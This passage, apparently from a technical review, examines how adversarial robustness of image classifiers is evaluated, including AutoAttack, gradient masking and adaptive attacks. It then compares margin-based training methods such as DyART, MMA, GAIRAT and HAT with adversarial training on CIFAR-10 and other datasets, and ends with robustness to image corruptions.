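Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −200/400 = −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels at every input, so the gradient doesn't change either. The same scaling reduces cross-entropy from 0.14 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision stores as zero. Attacking the plain logit margin also avoids the vanishing gradient, but the margin's size still depends on the scale of the logits.

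The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. An untargeted attack may move towards a wrong class that seems close at first but is hard to reach. Targeting made an unusually large difference for MMA, lowering its robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%. Robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 46.03% to 44.28%. One possible reason is that MMA pushes the decision boundary back further in the directions an untargeted search finds than in those it misses.

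The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than maximising the loss within ε. It approximates the decision boundary linearly using gradients of the logits, so it avoids the vanishing factor in the cross-entropy gradient. It is a poor test of randomised classifiers because the adversarial examples it finds are so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the model can make them fail.

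Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries. It therefore works on models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. One such model uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so that tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB failed on every correctly classified image, so accuracy stayed at its clean level of 79.28%. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

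### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, where it was 0.03 points higher. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in eight. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the margin methods and for two forms of ordinary adversarial training. Epsilon is 8/255 or 0.031, and every figure is a percentage of test images.

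| Method | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| MMA | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 |
| Level-set loss | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Trainable class centres | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
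| Max-Mahalanobis, with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Max-Mahalanobis, without adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

For PGD adversarial training, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and the reported figure was only three points too high. The level-set model looks twice as robust under cross-entropy APGD as under the other gradient attacks. Croce and Hein traced this to the scale of the logits. Nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero without rescaling, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. The model's measured robustness was only three points below its published figure because Atzmon and colleagues had already found the problem and reported the lower result.

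The Max-Mahalanobis loss gives the clearest evidence about adversarial training. Under stronger attacks, an adversarially trained model with this loss kept 43.48% accuracy, while a deeper network trained with the same loss but without adversarial training fell to 0%. Cross-entropy APGD had left the deeper network at 89.48%. The distance between class centres explains why that attack overestimated robustness so much. Ten centres of length 10, spread as evenly as possible, lie about 14.9 apart. If each logit is minus the squared distance to a centre, an image whose features sit exactly on its own centre has a logit of 0 for the true class and −222 for every other class. That gap is more than enough for the whole cross-entropy gradient to round to zero in single precision.

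The result for Mustafa and colleagues' trainable centres needs another explanation, because cross-entropy APGD alone reduced accuracy to 8.16%. Their original test was weak because its ten PGD steps of ε/10 could move a pixel by at most ε in total, so an attack that started at one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other. It is unclear whether the re-tested model had adversarial training, because its clean accuracy of 89.16% matches none of the originally reported versions, which range from 90.45% without adversarial training to 91.89% with it. In either case, the model had almost no robustness, with an accuracy of 0.28% under attack.

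Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, high clean accuracy was a warning sign that reported robustness was overstated. Nine models had a clean accuracy above 89%. Eight of these lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy, and the ninth had used extra training data. None of the other 16 lost more than 12 points. At the time, models that seemed to gain robustness without the usual loss of clean accuracy had mostly been tested with weak attacks. High clean accuracy is a less useful warning sign now, because training on generated images produces models with clean accuracies above 93% that also remain robust under AutoAttack.

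### Signs of gradient masking

Some results make sense only if an attack is failing:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack, which should be stronger.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one that has them.
- Accuracy stays above chance when epsilon is very large.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the last sign. A defence that combined several networks through error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with that ε can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The original attack must have failed on many images, because of a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the implementation. Tramèr and colleagues removed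 the chain, changed the loss, targeted each wrong class and restarted the attack several times. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. Mustafa and colleagues looked for all of them and concluded that their method did not mask gradients. For the model without adversarial training, one-step attacks left 67.7% accuracy and PGD left 27.2%. Attacks built on another network were weaker still, and accuracy fell to zero as epsilon grew. But such comparisons can all give the expected results when every attack is too weak. Even Square Attack would not have revealed a problem with the model that Croce and Hein re-tested, since it left 33.91% accuracy, slightly more than the reported figure.

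Pang and colleagues also used a gradient-free attack, which estimates gradients from random samples. As they raised the number of samples per step from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, closer to the white-box results. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, but it could equally mean that both attacks were still far from the worst case. Another of their results is a better clue that the attacks fell short. When epsilon doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of a network adversarially trained with cross-entropy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, but with the Max-Mahalanobis loss and the same adversarial training, it fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%.

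A tester can check for gradient masking directly by counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero, dividing the logits by 10 or 100 and repeating the attack, or replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the logits. A large drop in accuracy under attack after rescaling is strong evidence of masking, since rescaling alone does not change any predictions.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

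An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it. The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 images but no image falls to both, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, while together they leave 40%.

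By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with an adaptive evaluation, but many of these evaluations were poor. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the defences' designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited their own.

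The Max-Mahalanobis loss was among the 13 defences attacked in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses". The trained model's largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, so their scale was not the only obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the attack's cross-entropy objective with one that moved the image's features towards each of the other class centres in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

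Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis loss itself, including one that moves features towards another class's centre, although Tramèr and colleagues say that the original paper had no adaptive analysis. Those attacks left accuracy at about 25%, so targeting the right objective was not enough to break the defence completely. The more successful attack tried every wrong class, which probably explains part of the difference.

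Tramèr and colleagues also examined defences that add a component to adversarial training, and found that many were less robust than adversarial training alone. They explain that the added component can make the training attack fail, so the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks. A margin term that inflates the logit gap could have the same effect, so a combined method needs to be compared with plain adversarial training under an attack that still works when the gap is inflated.

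Researchers disagree about how far such testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues insist that it cannot be, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Croce and Hein agree that AutoAttack is not the ultimate attack and call it a minimum test. AutoAttack has nevertheless performed well without being adapted to each defence. It reduced the accuracy of the Max-Mahalanobis model without adversarial training to zero, and it showed that k-Winners-Take-All was less robust than reported, although that model still classified 18.50% of images correctly. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a better attack might still break a model that scores well.

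### How much AutoAttack misses

For the leading adversarially trained models, the known gap between reported robust accuracy and accuracy under stronger attacks is small. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, attacked 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models. Their attack increases the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability. Combined with targeted APGD, it took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and found lower robust accuracy on every model, but only by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

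They also ran 17 attacks together on the ten leading CIFAR-10 models. Nine of the models had robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. The tenth fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%. These differences are much smaller than the drops of 2020, and most are too small to affect a comparison between training methods.

The new loss would not be a safe replacement for AutoAttack on margin-trained models. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, and it also vanishes when the true class's probability rounds to 1. Xie and colleagues tested the loss on models that had already done well under AutoAttack, where the gradient is unlikely to vanish in this way.

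Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object more broadly that AutoAttack tests a single epsilon and does not show how close its result is to the worst case. They prefer attacks such as FAB, which search for the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier. These attacks give a curve of robust accuracy against epsilon, because robust accuracy at each epsilon is the share of images whose smallest such change exceeds it. If the attacks always found the smallest change, the curve would show how the classifier's margins are distributed, and robust accuracy at 8/255 would be one point on it.

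Such curves can cross. In the earlier example, the classifier with margins of 0.04 on both inputs does better at an epsilon of 0.03, but at 0.05 its robust accuracy is 0%, while the classifier with margins of 0.01 and 0.09 still has 50%. Scionis and colleagues found that this happens often in practice. When they moved epsilon away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the l-infinity ranking. A margin method can therefore look better or worse than adversarial training depending on which epsilon the test uses.

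To judge an attack, they compare it with the best result for each image from a large pool of attacks. The score is the area between the attack's curve and a flat line at clean accuracy, divided by the corresponding area for the pool's best curve. Suppose the smallest successful changes the pool found for two images have sizes 0.02 and 0.04, and the attack being scored needs 0.03 and 0.04. Up to an epsilon of 0.04, the area under the flat line is 0.04, the area under the best curve is 0.03, and the area under the attack's curve is 0.035. The score is (0.04 − 0.035)/(0.04 − 0.03) = 0.5.

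Scionis and colleagues then built small sets of attacks that score well for a given number of passes through the model, and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 held-out models. In the l2 norm, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the l-infinity norm, their set matched or beat it on 10 of the 13. The score compares an attack only with the best results from a pool of known attacks, so an attack can score a perfect 1 and still miss adversarial inputs that every attack in the pool also missed.

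## Whether margin objectives improve on adversarial training under equal conditions

In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared margin methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same network, equal tuning and a strong attack. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, the margin method DyART was 1.5 percentage points more robust than plain adversarial training but only 0.4 points more robust than TRADES. Three other margin methods did worse than plain adversarial training.

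### The 2023 comparison

Every model was a WRN-28-10 (a WideResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width), trained for 200 epochs with weight averaging and early stopping but no extra data. The table gives each method's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack at five values of epsilon, in per cent.

| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
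| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 78.33 | 70.82 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| MART | 83.37 | 76.58 | 70.19 | 52.91 | 35.16 | 18.80 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 |
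| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the weights as well as the images. MART is related to TRADES. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), it multiplies the consistency penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class on the clean image, so the penalty has the most weight when that probability is low. GAIRAT and MAIL weight the training images by an estimate of their margins.

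DyART outperforms TRADES mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads by 2.6 points. TRADES is ahead at the two largest values of epsilon, by 0.9 and 0.8 points. Compared with plain adversarial training, DyART is more robust and has nearly equal clean accuracy.

### How secure DyART's lead is

The researchers who developed DyART ran this comparison themselves. They say they chose every method's settings for the best robust accuracy at 8/255, but they publish results for alternative settings only for DyART. Of the 12 DyART settings they list for this network, six score higher than TRADES at 8/255 and six score lower. All 12 beat plain adversarial training, with scores from 53.50% to 54.82%. The setting in the main table is not the highest-scoring of the 12, so they did not simply pick the best test score.

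DyART's lead over TRADES is 41 of the 10,000 test images. The reported spreads are 0.14 points for DyART and 0.19 for TRADES. If these are standard deviations between training runs, the lead is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, which is some evidence of a real difference but not conclusive.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) independently trained the same architecture with TRADES, using early stopping and no extra data. Their best checkpoints scored 54.37% and 54.57% in two set-ups, so Xu and colleagues' TRADES score was not unusually low. The higher of these scores is only 0.12 points below DyART's, so slightly different training choices were enough to remove most of DyART's lead, although that checkpoint's clean accuracy of 84.41% is about 1.1 points lower than DyART's.

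Xu and colleagues repeated the test with group normalisation, a different way of rescaling values inside the network, and half as many epochs. DyART again came first at 8/255, with 50.03% against 49.29% for TRADES and 46.27% for adversarial training. The ranking of these three methods held, but the new set-up lowered DyART's accuracy by 4.7 points, far more than its lead over TRADES in either test.

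On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the comparison used a smaller network, ResNet-18. At an epsilon of 8/255, robust accuracy was 18.02% for DyART, 17.79% for MART, 16.76% for TRADES and 16.46% for adversarial training. DyART's lead over MART is about the size of the spreads, but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points higher (49.71% against 45.51%). DyART was also the most robust method at the other four values of epsilon. With group normalisation, however, MART was more robust than DyART at 16/255.

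The comparison did not equalise computation. A DyART step took about twice as long as a TRADES step. Searching for the boundary in 10 iterations instead of 20 cut the extra time to about 30%, but the main results used 20.

### Weighting images by an estimated margin

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) uses the usual attacked images but gives those near the decision boundary more weight in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) presents this partly as a remedy for robust overfitting. The method estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), the weight never increases as this count rises, and the weights average 1 across the training set, so extra weight on one image means less on the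 others.

The step count is a crude measure of an image's distance from the decision boundary. In Xu and colleagues' test, GAIRAT used ten steps of size 0.007 within a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. An attack that keeps moving in one direction reaches that limit on the fifth step, and later steps can only search within it. An image that withstands eight steps may therefore be no farther from the boundary than one that withstands four. Images that withstand all ten steps get the same count, whatever their margins.

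*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAIL, which weights images using the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, instead of counting steps. This measure ignores how quickly the logits change with the input. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 4 that shrinks by 40 per unit of distance, and another has a logit margin of 1 that shrinks by 5. With two classes, the probability gaps are 0.96 and 0.46, so MAIL gives more weight to the second image, even though the first is 0.1 from the boundary and the second is 0.2 away. Ngnawé and colleagues found that logit margins often rank images well within a finished model, so such reversals may not be typical, but MAIL cannot detect them.

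In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) independently tested GAIRAT by retraining it on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplying its logits by 10 while computing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from the reported 53.76% to 43.89%. A longer attack with restarts reduced it to 43.27%, below the 46.08% that Mądry and colleagues' model kept under the same attack without scaling. Scaling the logits weakened the attack on that model.

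In the previous section, some attacks failed because the logits were too far apart. GAIRAT may have the opposite problem, with logits that are too close together. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If the true class has a logit of 1.0 and two wrong classes have 0.6 and 0.2, the first wrong class gets only 1.5 times the weight of the second. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this ratio to 55, so the attack concentrates on the boundary that is probably easiest to cross. Hitaj and colleagues describe the problem more generally as subtle gradient masking, which even 200 PGD steps did not reveal.

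*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that MAIL's accuracy also tends to fall as the attacker scales up the logits. In Xu and colleagues' test, adding MAIL to TRADES lowered robust accuracy by 4.1 points. GAIRAT had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods but was 15 points less robust than plain adversarial training. Poor estimates probably explain only part of this. Giving less weight to images that seem safe also means that training does less to keep them safe.

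### Adding a margin penalty to adversarial training

A margin term can also supplement adversarial training. Liu and Chan added their gradient penalty to several methods and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack at an epsilon of 0.031. Their network, a WRN-34-10, was somewhat deeper than Xu and colleagues'. Computing a separate gradient for each class would take too long on such a network, so they penalised the squared gradient of one weighted average of the logits, which gave larger logits more weight.

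| Method | Robust accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Clean accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.31 | 52.20 | 87.35 | 85.74 |
| TRADES | 52.19 | 52.73 | 82.95 | 83.03 |
| MART | 51.40 | 52.16 | 83.62 | 83.55 |
| Adversarial training with MAIL | 45.07 | 46.25 | 86.96 | 87.33 |
| TRADES with MAIL | 51.97 | 53.29 | 84.82 | 85.37 |

The gains are 1.9 points over plain adversarial training and 0.5 over TRADES, similar to DyART's. TRADES is already a form of margin regularisation, so adding another margin term may improve it less.

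These results are less certain than DyART's because the table doesn't report the spread between runs. The baseline for plain adversarial training also seems weak. It is 2.9 points below the result Xu and colleagues got with a smaller network, and adding the penalty still leaves it a point below. Liu and Chan did tune the baselines' weight decay, so the penalty's benefit is not merely due to too little ordinary regularisation.

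It is also unclear whether larger margins caused the gains. Adding the penalty to adversarial training on a small convolutional network raised accuracy under PGD from 32.5% to 33.4%, but the average estimated margin on test images fell from 1.09 to 1.08. The margin estimate is a first-order approximation, so it could have missed a real increase.

In Liu and Chan's results, the effect of MAIL again depends on the attack. Adding MAIL to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.55% to 55.42% under ten-step PGD, but lowered it by 5.2 points under AutoAttack. Some of that loss may be due to robust overfitting, because the MAIL results come from the final epoch, while the baseline results come from the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

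They also tested hypersphere embedding, which fixes the lengths of the feature vectors and the last layer's weight vectors so training can't lower the loss by increasing them. It raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training by 6.8 points under ten-step PGD but by only 1.6 under AutoAttack, and it lowered the accuracy of TRADES by 0.7. Evidently, preventing the network from inflating its logits isn't enough to make it much more robust.

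### MMA and an unknown epsilon

The best defence of MMA is that it does not train for a single value of epsilon, so a test at 8/255 favours methods trained at exactly 8/255. If this explained its low score, MMA should match those methods at other values.

In Xu and colleagues' results, MMA is less accurate than plain adversarial training at all five values of epsilon, by between 2.3 and 9.2 points, and its clean accuracy is also lower. Averaged over the five values, its accuracy is 44.6%, compared with 50.5% for adversarial training and 52.2% for TRADES. It is also less accurate than adversarial training at every value with group normalisation. Croce and Hein had already found it less accurate than adversarial training at 8/255 on other trained models.

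The results from Xu and colleagues do not completely refute the defence. They tested only one MMA cap, 32/255, and chose MMA's settings for 8/255, as they did for the other methods. They did not test between 16/255 and 32/255, where MMA might do relatively better, although it classifies only 13.8% of images correctly at 16/255.

DyART is better evidence for training without a fixed epsilon. The version in the main table excludes margins beyond 16/255. Raising this threshold to 32/255, with other settings adjusted, gave robust accuracy of 38.41% at 12/255 and 26.30% at 16/255, well above TRADES. This version was less accurate on clean images (81.52%) and slightly less robust than TRADES at 8/255 (53.50%). TRADES therefore leads at 16/255 in the main table only because of the threshold Xu and colleagues chose for DyART.

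But TRADES has an equivalent setting, the epsilon used in training, which stayed at 8/255. A matched test at 16/255 would also include TRADES and plain adversarial training with larger training epsilons. Without those runs, the results show that DyART can trade accuracy on small attacks for accuracy on large ones, but not that it does so more efficiently than adversarial training.

### The view that margins can be too large

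Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that adversarial training already enlarges margins more than necessary in the directions an attack takes, which may be one reason clean accuracy falls. If the boundary moves too far from a picture of a cat, the classifier can label real pictures of dogs as cats.

Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a term to TRADES that limits this movement. *HALO* (2025) describes how it builds its helper examples:

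1. Attack the image x in the usual way to find a change δ within epsilon.
2. Double the change, which gives the helper example x + 2δ.
3. Ask an ordinarily trained network to classify the attacked image x + δ, and use its answer as the helper's label.
4. Train the robust network to give the helper example that label, in addition to the usual TRADES objective.

An ordinary network usually misclassifies attacked images, so the helper's label is often wrong for the original image. For example, an attack might move an image of a cat by 8/255 so that the ordinary network classifies it as a dog. The TRADES part of the loss penalises a change from "cat" at 8/255, while the helper term trains the model to predict "dog" at 16/255. Together they favour a boundary between those distances. If the ordinary network still classifies the attacked image as a cat, the helper's label is "cat" and the helper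 term pushes the boundary outwards.

HAT therefore goes further than DyART's threshold, because it penalises many large margins instead of just ceasing to reward them.

*HALO* reports that HAT achieves a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, at a similar level of robustness. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT's scores without generated data. A ResNet-18 had 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a WRN-34-10 had 86.12% and 51.75%. Liu and Chan's TRADES model, also a WRN-34-10, had 82.95% and 52.19%, so HAT's clean accuracy was 3.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.4 points lower.

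Plain adversarial training, with 87.35% clean and 50.31% robust accuracy, is at the other end of the trade-off. On a straight line between these two models, a clean accuracy of 86.12% would correspond to a robust accuracy of about 50.8%. HAT is about one percentage point above this line. The scores come from separate experiments, so differences between laboratories could explain this modest improvement.

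DyART's results support the idea behind HAT, that excessive margin lowers clean accuracy. With equal weight on all margins below the threshold, raising the threshold from 16/255 to 20/255 lowered clean accuracy from 85.10% to 82.23%. Robust accuracy barely changed at 8/255, from 54.78% to 54.82%, but rose from 21.55% to 24.80% at 16/255. Whether a margin is excessive therefore depends on the attacks the classifier has to withstand, so large margins and HAT can each suit different threat models.

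### Whether the gain survives more data

Training on images from diffusion models raises robustness far more than any of these changes to the objective. With 10 million generated images, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and its clean accuracy from 85.55% to 93.69%. Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with TRADES on the same architecture, but they used twice as many generated images and trained for longer.

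| Method | Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 10 million | 1,200 | 1,024 | 93.69 | 63.89 |
| TRADES | 10 million | 400 | 512 | 91.25 | 64.19 |
| TRADES | 20 million | 1,200 | 2,048 | 92.43 | 66.31 |
| TRADES | 20 million | 2,400 | 2,048 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

An epoch here covers 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set. DyART therefore trained on three times as many images as the 400-epoch TRADES run, counting repeats, but was 0.3 points less robust. When both trained for 1,200 epochs, TRADES was 2.4 points more robust.

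The number of generated images explains very little of this gap. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, robust accuracy was 64.19% with 10 million images, 64.27% with 20 million and 64.53% with 50 million. Training time mattered much more. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

DyART has higher clean accuracy than any of these TRADES runs, so the results may reflect different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. With 1 million generated images, Wang and colleagues lowered the weight of the TRADES penalty from 5 to 2, which raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point. If this change had the same effect on their 1,200-epoch model, the model would have about 93.8% clean and 65.3% robust accuracy, matching DyART on clean images and exceeding its robust accuracy by 1.4 points.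 This is a rough extrapolation, since the two experiments used different amounts of data and training.

Xu and colleagues did not tune DyART for the larger dataset, though they expect tuning would help, and they used a lower learning rate than Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also softened the training labels slightly, which added 0.5 points of robustness in one of their tests. DyART could therefore be competitive in a matched test, but these results provide no evidence that it keeps its small lead when data are plentiful.

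### Margin objectives since 2023

Recent work has done more to explain why some margin losses fail than to show an advantage over adversarial training. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) started from Elsayed and colleagues' first-order margin loss and added parts of DyART one at a time. They trained VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with cross-entropy APGD alone. The table shows the version of each method that did best under APGD.

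| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| The same after initial ordinary training | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| The same with DyART's exponential cost | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| Full DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD alone, the first-order loss with an exponential cost would have ranked well above DyART, although it provides almost no robustness. Brooks and colleagues conclude from the APGD results that initial ordinary training and the exponential cost are both valuable, but the AutoAttack results suggest that these additions mainly made the cross-entropy attack fail. On its own, replacing the first-order estimate with a search for the boundary left AutoAttack accuracy at 0%.

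Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes the margin's gradient more accurately. The linear example shows why this could matter. The first-order loss divides by the size of the gradient but treats that size as a constant to save computation. For the input (1, 1) and weights (3, −1), the estimated margin is 2/4 = 0.5. Doubling the weights raises the gap from 2 to 4. With the divisor held at 4, the estimated margin rises to 1, although the true margin is still 4/8 = 0.5. Training can therefore keep inflating the logits without moving the boundary, and large logits make cross-entropy attacks fail.

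DyART computes its update at the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 1.5), where the score is zero. Doubling the weights leaves the score there at zero, so scaling up the logits does not improve the objective. Raising the score at that point requires changing the direction of the weights, which moves the boundary.

Even DyART's results depended on how Brooks and colleagues selected the model. The version with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, had only 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. They did not include an adversarially trained VGG-16 or report the spread between runs. Their 33.24% result therefore confirms that DyART can produce real robustness on another architecture, but not that it produces more than adversarial training would.

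The reported gains from other recent changes to adversarial training are about as large as DyART's in 2023. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that its method, HICAT, scored 56.20% under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10, compared with 54.48% for the method it builds on. HICAT gained about 1.3 points on both a ResNet-50 and an ImageNet transformer. An improvement of one or two points over a chosen baseline is therefore not strong evidence for margin objectives in particular, especially when better data can add nine points.

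## Whether accuracy on shifted data improves

In tests with no attacker, adversarial training generally makes a classifier better at recognising noisy pictures but worse at recognising foggy ones. On CIFAR-10, it raises average accuracy on corrupted images by eight to ten percentage points when epsilon is very small, but by much less, or not at all, at the larger epsilon that researchers use to resist attacks. The gains are small on larger photographs, and accuracy on newly collected photographs barely improves.

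### The test sets

The 15 corruption types chosen by Hendrycks and Dietterich fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

With five levels of severity, this gives 75 altered versions of each test image. The usual score is average accuracy over all 75.

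Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on natural shifts, using several sets of unmodified pictures. ImageNetV2 is Recht and colleagues' re-collection of the ImageNet test set. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two sets of video frames allow two tests each: accuracy on one chosen frame, and accuracy counting only the worst prediction among about 20 neighbouring frames. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified.

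### Comparing models of equal clean accuracy

To measure effective robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special method for robustness. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2 it fits almost perfectly. Effective robustness is then

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

A positive ρ is not enough to make a method useful, because the method may lower accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model without the method.

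Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on clean data and 60% on shifted data, and adversarial training changes these scores to 64% and 52%. If ordinary networks with 64% clean accuracy typically score 47% on the shifted data, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +5 points. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because the original network is still more accurate on the shifted data.

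### Noise and blur, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues compared several ways of training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The low-pass network receives images only after a filter has removed fine detail. AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes.

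| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
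| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

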